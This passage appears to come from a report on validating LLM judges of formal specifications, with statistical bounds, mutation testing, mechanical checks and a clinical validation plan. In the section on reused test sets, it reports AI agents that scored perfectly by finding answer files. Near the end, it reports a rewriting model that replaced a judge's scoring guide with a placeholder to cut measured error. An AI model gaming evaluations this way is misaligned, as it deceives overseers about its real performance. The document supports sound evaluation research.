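Here *r* is the share from step 4, *n* is the size of the large sample, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct outputs in the labelled sample.

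Suppose the limit on a system's failure rate is 10%, the judge evaluates 10,000 specifications, and the error rates and label counts are like those for GPT-5.3-Codex. If the system fails exactly 10% of the time, the judge would reject 0.1 × 0.743 + 0.9 × 0.077 = 14.4% of its specifications. The margin is 2.3 percentage points, so the system passes if the judge rejects less than 12.1%. The correction formula converts this to a failure rate of 6.6%. A system that really fails 8% of the time will therefore usually not pass, even though it meets the limit.

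Most of this strictness comes from not knowing the judge's error rates exactly. If they were known, the margin would shrink to 0.6 points, and a system could pass with an estimated failure rate of up to 9.1%. Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap. More expert labels or reliable prior limits on the judge's error rates would narrow it, but if those limits are wrong, the test may certify unsafe systems too often.

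A test that used only the 527 expert labels would be less strict here than the test with the judge, since it would certify the system with up to 41 failures, or 7.8%. Feng and colleagues derive the exact condition under which adding a judge helps, and GPT-5.3-Codex's error rates don't meet it in this example. With a limit of 1%, the judge would be no help, because the threshold would be 6.0% and the judge would wrongly reject about 7.7% of a flawless system's outputs.

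Feng and colleagues tested small models that classified abusive comments, and a chatbot whose answers people had labelled as safe or unsafe. Over 1,000 repetitions of each setup, their test broadly kept the risk of wrongful certification to the chosen 5%. It certified more of the acceptable systems than a test using expert labels alone when the judge was good, and fewer when the judge was poor. Prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that uses a judge's verdicts to make an estimate from human labels more precise, usually did better than the new test. However, the new test has the advantage of showing which of the judge's errors is causing trouble.

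One of their examples shows that the 5% risk is real. The test certified a classifier that was wrong 41% of the time, when the limit was 30%. In the sample of 25 labelled comments, the judge happened to reject 9 of the 17 that the classifier had got right, so its false rejection rate appeared to be 53%. In three other samples of 25, the estimate was between 0% and 16%. The inflated estimate made the judge's many rejections look like false alarms. The experts' labels alone, with 8 errors in 25, would have led to the right decision.

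The test also relies on approximations that work poorly for very small samples and rare failures. A safety-critical task may involve both.

### How much evidence rare errors need

A judge that accepts none of the wrong items in a test may still accept some later. If its true false acceptance rate is *r*, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent wrong items is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time is the upper bound at 95% confidence:

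> *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

With 300 wrong items and no false acceptances, the upper bound on the false-acceptance rate is about 1%. To lower it to 0.1%, the organisation needs about 3,000 wrong items, again with no false acceptances. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion by sampling alone would take about three billion runs, all without failure.

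*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), on the risks of AI agents, traces such bounds to work by the statisticians Clopper and Pearson in 1934. But many safety tests are still too small for the claims people might base on them. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of giving none in a test of 520 prompts. The largest test in that review had 2,100 prompts, which can support a bound no lower than 0.14%.

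The requirement grows if the judge makes a mistake during the test. *CORE-RL* (2026), on software agents that learn by trial and error, gives the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence:

| Failures seen | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45 |
| 1 | 77 |
| 2 | 105 |
| 10 | 306 |

An organisation should choose the number of trials before it starts. If it keeps adding trials after each failure until the result looks good enough, the stated confidence no longer holds. *RubricWorld* (2026), which concerns the scoring criteria for LLM graders, applies a useful rule in advance. It classifies a claim as unsupported if the sample is so small that even a perfect result could not establish the limit.

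For a false acceptance rate, only wrong items count towards *n*. If 5% of a clinic's risk assessments contain a dangerous omission, its experts would have to label about 6,000 assessments to find 300 of them, and 60,000 to find 3,000. This is a strong reason to plant errors. The cases must also differ enough to count as independent, since 300 assessments that all omit the same drug mostly test whether the judge detects that one omission.

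The organisation may not need such a low false acceptance rate if wrong items are rare. With 5% of items wrong, a false acceptance rate of 1% and GPT-5.3-Codex's sensitivity, only about 1 accepted item in 1,750 would be wrong. Experts can also check the accepted-error rate directly by examining a random sample of accepted items. If they find no errors in 300, the rate for that mix of items is probably below 1%. This takes far fewer labels than finding 300 wrong items, but it gives little evidence of how the judge would perform if the mix got worse.

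### Weighing errors by severity

Minimising the total number of errors makes sense only if all errors cost the same. Imagine a strict judge with a false acceptance rate of 5% and a false rejection rate of 30%. In a batch of 1,000 specifications of which 20% are wrong, it would make 10 false acceptances and 240 false rejections. GPT-5.3-Codex, at its measured rates, would make 51 and 62. The strict judge makes more than twice as many errors in total, but it is the better choice if a false acceptance does more than 4.3 times as much harm as a false rejection:

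> (240 − 62) / (51 − 10) = 4.3

If only 5% of the specifications are wrong, the strict judge prevents fewer false acceptances and causes more false rejections, so the ratio has to be about 20. It could easily be higher than that for flight-control software, but it probably isn't for a tool that sorts draft code for a programmer to review.

False acceptances also differ from one another. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate four kinds of faulty specification with a program that searches a sorted list for a number. It should return the first position where the number occurs, or −1 if it is absent. The consequences of accepting each fault are quite different:

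| Fault | Example | Result if the judge accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Allows wrong outputs | Any position of the number will do, not only the first | A wrong program can pass the proof checker |
| Excludes valid inputs | The list may not contain repeated numbers | The proof does not cover lists with repeats, so the program may fail on them |
| Forbids correct outputs | The program may not return −1 | A correct program cannot pass, and someone loses time finding out why |
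| Allows invalid inputs | The list need not be sorted | A correct program may not pass, because it relies on a sorted list |

Attempting a proof will often expose the last two faults but not the first two, as with CLEVER's references. A judge that catches most of the harmless faults could have a fairly low false acceptance rate even if it misses most of the dangerous ones.

A weighted rate makes this visible. Suppose 100 risk assessments are faulty, 90 of them with minor omissions and 10 with omissions that could kill a patient. A judge misses 2 of the minor ones and 5 of the dangerous ones, so its ordinary false acceptance rate is 7%. If a dangerous omission counts as much as 100 minor ones, the weighted rate is

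> (2 × 1 + 5 × 100) / (90 × 1 + 10 × 100) = 46%

The weights are value judgments, and people can reasonably disagree about them, so the organisation should choose them before it sees the results and check whether other plausible weights would change the decision. For the most severe errors, a separate limit is safer than an average, because an average lets good results on minor faults offset a fatal one. But a separate limit needs its own evidence. If the judge had caught all 10 dangerous omissions, its false acceptance rate for them could still be as high as 26%.

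### Using the judge to supplement human ratings

So far, the experts' labels have mostly served to measure the judge. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) objects to the usual practice of discarding these labels once the judge has passed and relying on its ratings alone. Kim proposes to keep the experts' ratings as the quantity to estimate and to use the judge's ratings to improve the estimate.

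The judge rates every item, and experts rate a random sample of the same items. In the simplest version, the estimate is the judge's average for the whole batch plus the average difference between the experts' and the judge's ratings in the sample. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 1,000 risk assessments. Nurses check a random 100 and accept 76, while the judge accepted 84 of the same 100. The difference is −8 points, so the estimate for the batch is 72%. The nurses' sample alone would have given 76%, but the judge's higher acceptance rate in the sample suggests that the sample was slightly better than the batch as a whole.

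This method works even if the judge's error rates have changed since an earlier batch, because the experts' sample comes from the current one. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the organisation controls each item's chance of selection. Statisticians call the estimate doubly robust because it is valid if either the model of the ratings or the model of the selection is right. Here the organisation knows the selection probabilities exactly.

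The number of expert ratings needed depends on *R*², the squared correlation between the judge's predictions and the experts' ratings. Let *n*\* be the number of ratings the experts would need without a judge, *N* the number of items the judge rates, and *π* the share of those that experts also rate. The design gives the same precision when

> *N*/*n*\* = 1 + (1 − *R*²)(1 − *π*)/*π*

If the experts alone would need 200 ratings and *R*² is 0.7, then 65 expert ratings are enough when the judge rates 2,000 items. With 100 expert ratings, the judge needs to rate only 400. However many items the judge rates, the experts must still do at least 1 − *R*² of the original work, which is 60 ratings in this example. GPT-5.3-Codex could not safely judge specifications alone, but it would still be useful alongside experts. *R*² for its verdicts is about 0.47, so having it judge 2,000 items would reduce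 the number of expert labels needed from 200 to about 111.

Experts can also rate a larger share of the items where the judge predicts their ratings poorly. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and LLMs, measured by a version of kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects. In one of Kim's examples, the judge rates 500 easy items, with an *R*² of 0.8, and 500 hard ones, with an *R*² of 0.3. The best plan needs expert ratings of 33 easy items and 61 hard ones, or 94 in total, compared with about 101 if experts check the same share of each type. Comparing the best plan with a poor one, which needs 195, exaggerates the benefit. In Kim's wider comparison with equal shares, the saving was at most 12.9%.

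The calculation needs a value for *R*² before the study begins, usually from a small pilot. If the pilot makes the judge look better than it is, the organisation will collect too few expert ratings, so Kim advises planning with a cautious value. The method also treats the experts' ratings as correct and assumes one rater per item.

Kim accepts that a judge may replace people where the task is well defined and errors do little harm, but not in areas such as safety assessment. Even when the judge only supplements human review, it helps to estimate an average but does not identify which items are wrong. If nurses check 65 of 2,000 live risk assessments, the clinic may learn quite accurately how many contain a dangerous omission, but the other 1,935 patients still depend on the judge alone.

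## Testing judges with planted errors and mechanical checks

Experts may have to read tens of thousands of ordinary items to find enough wrong ones to test a judge. A tester can instead plant an error in an item that experts have approved, knowing in advance that the judge should reject the altered copy. The experts check the originals once, and the tester can reuse the copies whenever the model or the prompt changes.

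Software engineers have long planted errors in programs to check whether a set of tests catches them, a method called mutation testing. They call each altered copy of the program a mutant, and the share of mutants that the tests detect is the kill ratio.

### A planted error in the sorting specification

A tester could give a judge the full sorting specification, with its ordering and permutation requirements, as the reference and ask it to score five candidates:

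| Candidate | Effect of the change | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | Top score |
| "Permutation" becomes "each number occurs as often in the output as in the input" | None, because the two mean the same | Top score |
| "Ascending" becomes "strictly ascending" | No program can sort a list with repeated numbers | Lower score |
| "Permutation" becomes "same members" | For [2, 1, 2], the output [1, 2] becomes acceptable | Lower score |
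| No permutation requirement | The empty list becomes acceptable for every input | Still lower score |

A judge that scored the candidates 10, 10, 6, 7 and 3 would do well. A judge that scored them 10, 6, 9, 9 and 9 would be reacting to the wording, and would barely lower its score when a change lets a useless program meet the specification. A judge that scored them 10, 10, 9.5, 9 and 8.5 would lower its scores only for the faulty versions, but with a pass mark of 8 it would still accept all of them.

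Deleting a line does not always introduce an error. If the original also required the output to be as long as the input, deleting that requirement would change nothing, because a permutation always has the same length. A judge that still gave the top score would be right, but the test would count it as wrong. To avoid this, the tester should find an example that one version accepts and the other rejects, such as the output [1, 2] for the input [2, 1, 2].

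### Four properties of a reliable judge

Hersch, Miranda and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a protocol for judges of Lean theorems and specifications in *Certifying the Judge*. Their aim is to avoid collecting new human ratings for every new judge, prompt or pass mark. The judge compares a candidate with a reference version, and the protocol tests four properties:

1. Identity: a candidate identical to the reference should score as identical.
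2. Bug monotonicity: inserting bugs should lower the score.
3. Specification monotonicity: removing parts of the specification should lower the score.
4. Stability: repeated runs and reworded prompts should not change the score.

The team combined the results into a trust index and ranked eight judge configurations by it. These included strong models with various prompts, weaker models, a program that measures how much of the text has changed, and random scoring. They then compared this ranking with one based on how well each configuration agreed with human ratings. The rank correlation, where 1 means the two rankings are identical, was 0.833 for the average of the human labels, 0.905 for one labelling pass and 0.738 for another.

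Specification monotonicity was the best single predictor of agreement with people, followed by bug monotonicity. Identity and stability predicted less, which makes sense because a judge that gives everything the top score has both properties. The program that measures changed text could in principle have all four, since its score falls with every edit and never varies between runs. Testing it on harmless changes, such as the reworded permutation requirement, would reveal the problem, because its score would fall for those too.

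Eight configurations are very few. The rank correlation is

> 1 − 6*D* / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *n* is the number of judges and *D* is the sum of the squared differences between each judge's two ranks. With eight judges, 0.833 corresponds to *D* = 14. A rough 95% interval around it runs from 0.3 to 0.97.

Including deliberately bad judges also makes a high correlation easier to reach. Suppose that random scoring and the text-comparison program took the last two places, in the same order, in both rankings. The other six judges would then account for all the disagreement, and the correlation among them would be only 1 − 84/210 = 0.6. An organisation choosing between two good models would care more about that figure than about the 0.833 for all eight.

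Even a perfect rank correlation would show only which judges are better than others, so the best of eight could still have a false acceptance rate of 30%. *CertJudge*, another version of the paper, presents the results as calibration evidence and does not claim that they apply to judges in use. The protocol is therefore a sensible way to discard bad judges before experts evaluate the rest.

RAND has released free software for similar tests. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) changed the formatting, wording and length of answers, and altered some answers to reverse the correct verdict. They tested four judges on four benchmarks, and no judge was reliable on all four.

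### Detecting errors without flagging everything

A judge that rejects every item detects every planted error, so a tester also has to measure its false alarms. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, did this with logs of AI agents working in a simulated patient-record system, pairing each faulty log with its correct original. Ghafouri started with 193 correct logs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one clinical error, such as a tenfold dose, the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory check. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as reordered fields.

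Six judges assessed the originals and the copies separately. Their score for telling them apart was

> (pairs where the judge flags only the faulty copy − pairs where it flags only the original) / all pairs

When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct logs. Their score was about zero, so their many correct flags on the faulty copies were no evidence that they could detect errors. When they also saw the agent's actions and the data the record system returned, and were told to check each step, false alarms fell to 7%. The score rose to 0.81 for errors that left the final answer unchanged and 0.68 for the others.

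More information did not always help the judges. Showing them the agent's reasoning reduced detection of wrongly reported values by 0.18, perhaps because the reasoning made the wrong value look justified. MedGemma, a model trained for medicine, did worse than the general model of the same size and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, compared mutation testing directly with human assessment. Their judges reviewed class diagrams, which show the main concepts in a software system, their properties and how they relate. The team used 11 kinds of change to make 547 faulty diagrams, and tested three models with two prompts each. Overall, the judges detected 82.4% of the planted defects. Experts also assessed the judges' complaints about ten unaltered diagrams, with these results:

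| Judge model | Planted defects detected | Complaints about unaltered diagrams that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87.1% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 86.6% | 35.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 73.4% | 31.6% |

GPT-5-mini looks as good as GPT-5.3-Codex if judged only by kill ratio, the share of planted defects caught, but nearly two thirds of GPT-5-mini's complaints were unfounded. A wordy judge has more chances to mention the planted defect. Across the six combinations of model and prompt, kill ratio had a correlation of 0.624 with the human assessments, and the two agreed on which combination was better in 11 of 15 pairs. The human assessments were also uncertain, because the annotators initially agreed on only 65% of the complaints.

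The results for each kind of change were more useful than the total because they showed that omissions were harder to notice, as with the missing bleomycin history. The judges detected 96% to 98% of the additions from an unrelated subject, but only 73% of the removed classes and 62% of the removed attributes. A test set made up mostly of unrelated additions would have given the judges a much higher overall score.

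### Mutating the program to test the specification

Planted errors can also test a specification without any judge. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P³*, built a benchmark of Lean specifications from 108 real software libraries and checked the specifications in three steps:

1. They ran the original program on test inputs and checked that its outputs satisfied the specification.
2. They changed the program's behaviour, ran it again and checked that the specification rejected the new outputs.
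3. A language model scored the specification from 1 to 5, looking for statements that were trivial or irrelevant.

For sorting, a tester could change the program so that it drops repeated numbers. If the specification requires only ascending order, it would accept the wrong outputs this produces on inputs with repeated numbers, which would show that the specification is too weak.

The specifications rejected 98.6% of the changed programs, and their average review score was equivalent to 82.7%. These figures describe the finished benchmark, after the team had revised each task until its two measures averaged at least 80%. A task whose specifications rejected every changed program could therefore pass with a review score of only 3 out of 5.

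Delcourt and colleagues changed the item under review to see whether the judge noticed. Li and colleagues tested specifications by checking whether a changed program still met them. An organisation could combine the two methods by using changed programs to find specifications that are demonstrably too weak, then counting how many of them its judge accepts.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

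A good result on planted errors is reassuring only if those errors are about as hard to detect as real ones. The best evidence on specifications suggests that planted errors are easier to detect. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) tested judges on Lean statements that included 160 planted errors and 129 other errors, mostly mistakes from their own project. By their published counts, GPT-5.5 missed 5 of the planted errors (3%) but 23 of the others (18%), even though the team had based the planted errors on mistakes from the project's history.

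The gap probably overstates the real difference. Of the 129 other errors, 100 came from the project's log of corrections, and mechanical checks had found 76 of those. Errors that a model reviewer caught easily may be underrepresented in the log.

Planted errors can look realistic and still be too uniform. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84% of the faulty programs written by models for students' work, and rated the models' errors as more plausible than the students' own. But the models mostly made mistakes in conditions and boundaries, whereas 28% of the students' programs fit none of the named error categories.

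The types of error planted in a test also matter. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), the judges found most of the false findings that the researchers had planted in reports, but they undercounted missing findings when a report had more than one. A test with only false findings would not have revealed the undercounting.

Planted errors can also be defective without anyone noticing. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, had language models write wrong answers in Turkish and asked judges to pick the correct ones. One judge's accuracy was 32 percentage points lower than on a similar English test, and the gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 to 500 items. The gap arose because a length limit meant for the judges' one-letter replies had cut many of the wrong answers to a few words. It disappeared after Ballı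 fixed the limit.

Ballı found the fault only by reading the answers, and recommends reading 15 to 20 from each source before calculating anything. Errors planted by a fixed rule, such as replacing the first number in a sentence, are easier to check. In a set of 50 such sentences, Ballı deliberately left 20 unchanged, and a simple text comparison found all 20. But a text comparison doesn't show whether an edit changed the meaning, so it would miss the redundant length requirement in the sorting example.

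A proof checker can confirm that an error planted in a proof is a real error. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) paired 250 correct Lean proofs with faulty versions. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, gave the correct proof the higher score in 70.1% of pairs. But the checker can already tell correct proofs from faulty ones, so this result is little evidence of how well a judge would assess faithfulness.

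The safest source of test errors is an organisation's own records. Caldwell, for example, used contributions that Mathlib's reviewers had sent back. A clinic with few recorded mistakes should add planted errors and report the detection rate for each kind separately.

Reusing a test set also lets developers tune the judge to it or AI agents find the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that scored 100% on 47 contract reviews because they had found files containing the expected answers. Without access to those files, they scored 68.1%. The perfect score was suspicious because one case mistakenly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest reviewer would do. Wahi now plants such impossible cases on purpose and treats a perfect score as a sign of cheating.

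### Numerical and vacuity checks

Mechanical checks can also work alongside the judge and block items that it wrongly accepts. Mei and Douglas are translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work from the US standards institute NIST, into Lean. They use three kinds of check:

- **Model review:** GPT-5.5 compares the Lean statement with the source. Separately, Gemini 3.1 Pro translates the Lean back into English without seeing any comments, and GPT-5.5 compares the result with the source.
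- **Numerical check:** Software converts the statement into calculations, picks sample values and tests whether the claimed equation or bound holds.
- **Vacuity check:** Software tests whether a trivial proof is enough. If a full proof exists, it also replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. A proof that still works does not depend on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other.

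A statement passes only if both model reviews find it faithful and neither mechanical check fails. The team compared this method with GPT-5.5 alone on three datasets:

| Dataset | Method | Accepted statements that were wrong | Correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own | Combined | 5 of 105 (4.8%) | 45.1% |
| | GPT-5.5 alone | 28 of 178 (15.7%) | 17.6% |
| Beyond Compilation | Combined | 3 of 154 (1.9%) | 38.4% |
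| | GPT-5.5 alone | 10 of 227 (4.4%) | 11.4% |
| ProofNet | Combined | 14 of 153 (9.2%) | 14.7% |
| | GPT-5.5 alone | 26 of 176 (14.8%) | 8.0% |

The combined method's extra false alarms, like those of any stricter judge, are easier to justify when many statements are wrong. In the team's dataset, where 61% were wrong, the method prevented 23 false acceptances and added 50 false alarms, about 2 for each false acceptance prevented. At the same error rates, a batch of 1,000 statements with only 50 wrong ones would have about 4 fewer false acceptances and about 261 more false alarms, roughly 66 for each false acceptance prevented. Mei and Douglas consider false alarms acceptable because AI agents sort through them before an expert does.

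The combined method also includes a second model review, so the improvement is not due to the mechanical checks alone. In the published breakdown for the two outside datasets, the mechanical checks caught only a few incorrect statements that the model reviews had missed, one in Beyond Compilation and three in ProofNet. Neither dataset includes proofs, so the software could not run the placeholder test on them.

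The mechanical checks did more to expose errors in the labels. In the Beyond Compilation data, a statement counted as correct if GPT-5.2 had given its translation at least 9 out of 10. Experts reviewed the flagged statements and found 61 defects among the 245 that GPT-5.2 had approved. Of these defects, 43 were in the source text and 18 in the translation. The numerical check had flagged 41 of the approved statements, and all 41 were defective.

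The team also found 2 defects among the ProofNet items labeled correct and 205 in RLM25, a set of about 620 statements from six research projects. RLM25 has no labels, so the team had assumed all its statements were correct. These are minimum figures, because the experts reviewed only what the checks flagged.

### Contradictory assumptions and a false bound

The team added the vacuity check after a mistake about the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics. The function is zero at infinitely many points in the complex plane. The source lists the zeros in the upper right quarter of the plane by their distance from the origin. The Lean version instead assumed a complete list of these zeros in order of increasing real part, which is their horizontal position.

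No such list exists, because the function has zeros with positive real parts arbitrarily close to 0. Whichever zero comes first, another has a smaller real part, just as there is no smallest positive fraction with which to start a list. The assumptions therefore contradict each other, which makes the theorem vacuous.

The translation differed from the source only in the order of the zeros. Every LLM judge in the comparison accepted the translation and Lean accepted the proof, so the fault was found only by the vacuity check.

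The numerical check found a different kind of fault in a textbook exercise from Beyond Compilation. The exercise claims that for certain functions there is a constant *C* that limits the size of an error term for every *m* and for every *z* of size at most 1. For the exponential function with *m* = 1, the claim becomes

> |*z*| ≤ *C*|*z*|²

Dividing by |*z*|² gives *C* ≥ 1/|*z*|. Since 1/|*z*| grows without limit as *z* approaches 0, no constant *C* works. The Lean translation was faithful to the exercise, so the judges that called it faithful were right. The exercise itself was false, but a judge of faithfulness isn't asked to find faults in the requirement.

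The numerical check cannot handle some statements, such as those with infinite sums. It also passes a statement that covers fewer values than the source does, because every value it tries still works. For a program specification, the closest equivalent is to run it on sample inputs and outputs, as Li and colleagues did.

### When a mechanical check overrules the judge

Wahi's rule for disagreements is that a mechanical rejection overrides a model's approval, never the reverse. The rule comes from running systems in which one model repeatedly rewrites instructions to improve a score. In one case, the rewriting model replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, and the software recorded a 3 out of 5 for each. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the placeholder guide.

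Under Wahi's rule, a change takes effect only if it passes the mechanical checks and a model reviewer approves it. It stays in effect only if measured performance does not fall. In about 50 rounds, the mechanical checks blocked or reversed 13 changes, 6 of them because performance had dropped. Wahi's paper is one developer's account without a comparison group, so it gives examples of what such checks can stop but does not measure how much they improve results.

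When applied to specifications, the rule can only remove items from those the judge accepts, so it cannot raise the false acceptance rate, though it can raise the false rejection rate. How much it helps depends on how many faults the checks can detect. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran automatic searches for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions on 1,527 labelled Lean statements. The searches flagged 47 statements. Only 2 of these were labelled "faithful", but both were false when a variable was 0.

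These flags were very reliable, but they caught only about 5% of the unfaithful statements, and an LLM judge had already rejected most of those. Giving the searches a veto changed seven of the judge's verdicts, five for the better, and raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 84.7%. Most unfaithful statements are true and consistent but about the wrong thing, which only a comparison with the informal text can reveal.

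The rule must also distinguish proof of a fault from a warning. A counterexample confirmed by Lean is proof, and no judge's opinion should outweigh it. If the software finds no guarantee that a divisor is nonzero, it should only issue a warning, because the guarantee may be somewhere it did not look. Ammanamanchi and colleagues let a language model dismiss such warnings after reading the surrounding code. Similarly, Che and colleagues' tool treats an unnecessary assumption as a remark for the reviewer, since a faithful statement can contain one.

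Mechanical checks can contain bugs. Four of the numerical check's 12 flags on RLM25 were false alarms, which Mei and Douglas trace to errors in connecting the Lean definitions to the calculation software. Their project therefore lets a human expert, but not an AI agent, approve a statement that has failed a check, for example when the source contains a misprint.

A specification can pass every other check and still be unfaithful to the problem it is meant to describe. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether language models can fix real software problems and prove the fixes correct. LLM judges assessed the models' specifications for five properties, including faithfulness to the reported problem. Of Claude Opus 4.8's specifications that passed on the other four, 36% failed on faithfulness.

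## A validation plan, human review and revalidation

Mechanical checks cannot settle whether a specification is faithful, so an organisation that uses an LLM judge must decide when to accept the judge's verdict without human review. Several public bodies and companies have published relevant advice, but most of it is voluntary and little of it sets numerical limits.

### Voluntary guidance and binding rules

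In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST published AI 800-2, a draft of recommended practices for automated tests of language models. Adoption is voluntary, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and the comment period ended on 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version. It has since published two drafts on other subjects. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a general method for designing tests of AI systems. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) concerns how much AI adds to what people can do ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the US government's new name for AI).

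The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the AI 800-2 draft and gives outside evaluators more specific advice about judges. It recommends comparing a judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample, keeping the logs of both the judge and the model under test, and adjusting prompts and settings on items not used in the final evaluation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests 2 to 5 items for first experiments, 70% to 80% of the items for adjustments and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so evaluators still have to decide whether, for example, 90% agreement with people is enough.

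The AI governance framework from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, treats a judge as an aid to human reviewers, not a complete replacement, especially in critical applications. It recommends that people review the outputs the judge flags, those on which it has low confidence, and a random sample of those it passes.

Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google recommended a three-part audit in October 2026. A team first runs the judge several times on the same output to see whether its scores change. Then it measures the judge's agreement with experts, corrected for chance. Finally, it uses several judges, either giving each one a single criterion or having at least two different models score the same output. Google suggests that comparing the models can reveal deterioration without immediate human review.

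That last suggestion is useful when the models begin to disagree, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Kohli's nine judges shared so many errors that they were worth only about two independent votes. In an Amazon article, *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

NASA's software engineering handbook gives the most cautious guidance. Its chapter on AI in general, *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, recommends that projects keep AI out of safety-critical uses unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case and risk controls. The chapter states that there is no provable way yet to certify AI for safety-critical roles, but it allows AI in safety-critical code if the project has a vetted plan for developing, training and testing it. The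 project also has to explain why it is using AI and whether the AI can act without other checks.

None of this advice binds a company outside the organisation that issued it. Even at NASA, the chapter is mostly recommendations, although AI software there must meet the agency's general software requirements. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but companies sign it voluntarily. In medicine, the binding rules come from the law on medical devices and, in Europe, the AI Act. A manufacturer must meet them whether a person or an automatic judge has checked its specifications.

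### MedJUDGE

The most detailed proposal comes from healthcare. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* found little in its 49 studies that would justify replacing clinicians. The 36 studies that used human experts had a median of only three experts, and nearly three quarters of the 49 reported no test for bias. None examined whether a judge's accuracy changed over time or whether the judge took a patient's circumstances into account.

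MedJUDGE, the review's proposed framework, first assigns each use to a risk tier. Tier A is for research and teaching. Tier B is for uses that can affect care indirectly, and a person must verify the output before any clinical use. Tier C is for uses that can directly influence care, such as medication alerts. Every tier requires tests for bias from position, format and length. The higher tiers add experts from several institutions, judges from several model families and continuous monitoring. The framework suggests one possible trigger for a formal review, which is people overriding the judge more than 15% of the time.

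It also limits how often a chain of judges may go wrong. If three judges assess a discharge summary one after another, and each is wrong 15% of the time, the chance of at least one error is

> 1 − 0.85³ = 39%

This exceeds the limits for tiers A (30%), B (10%) and C (5%). The calculation assumes independent errors and gives a harmless false alarm the same weight as a missed overdose, so it is a rough guide at best. The review calls the limits provisional because nobody has yet calibrated them on clinical tasks.

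### An illustrative plan for an infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers medicine or fluid into a patient's vein. Air in the line can enter the bloodstream and block a vessel, so the pump must stop when air appears. The following plan for judging the pump's formal specifications is an illustration with invented numbers.

Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 written requirements for a family of pumps. An AI system translates them into formal specifications, and an engineer currently reads every translation. The manufacturer wants an LLM judge to take over part of this reading. The judge's only task is to decide whether a specification means the same as its requirement. One requirement is:

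> When the sensor detects an air bubble of 0.1 millilitres or more, the pump stops within half a second and stays stopped until a nurse restarts it.

In words, a faithful specification would be:

> For every time *t* at which the sensor reads 0.1 millilitres or more, there is a time *u* between *t* and *t* + 0.5 seconds such that the motor is off from *u* until a nurse next restarts the pump.

A pump that never runs satisfies this specification, just as the empty list satisfied the ordering requirement. Another specification must require the pump to deliver the set dose when there is no air. The judge checks one specification against one requirement at a time, so it cannot detect that this second specification is missing. Engineers have to check the whole list of requirements and specifications. They also have to consider what happens if the sensor fails, because the specification refers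 to the sensor's reading, not the air itself.

The manufacturer next sorts the requirements by the harm that a wrong specification could do:

| Class | Number | Possible harm | Example | Who may accept a specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 100 | Air or a dangerous dose reaches a patient | The pump stops when air enters the line | Only a person, with the judge as a second reader |
| Serious | 600 | Treatment stops or an alarm comes late | An alarm sounds when the battery runs low | The judge, if its false acceptance rate is below 10% |
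| Minor | 300 | Staff lose time | The screen dims after two minutes | The judge, if its false acceptance rate is below 20% |

A person should assign each requirement's class, since a critical requirement in the wrong class could escape human review. If a language model did the sorting, it would be a judge too and need its own validation. MedJUDGE treats any component that scores, filters or ranks clinical content as a judge that needs validation, even if nobody calls it one.

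The manufacturer runs the judge in the background on the first 1,000 specifications while people keep making all the decisions. To provide reference labels, two engineers who know both the pumps and the formal language label each specification without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's labels. A third engineer settles disagreements, and the manufacturer keeps the original labels. Clinical staff answer questions about the requirement itself, such as whether several small bubbles in quick succession count as one large one.

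*Build an expert judge*, a guide from Google's Chrome for Developers, treats disagreement between experts as a sign that the scoring criteria need more work, and advises revising the criteria until the experts agree. The engineers should do this on older specifications before the background run. If they revised the criteria during the run, they would have to label new specifications, because those already labeled would no longer be a fair test.

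Suppose the engineers find 250 faulty specifications, of which 25 are critical, 150 serious and 75 minor. If the judge accepts at most 8 of the 150 serious ones, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the judge's false acceptance rate for that class is below 10%. The plan sets no such limit for the critical class, because 25 are far too few to establish that the rate is below a strict limit.

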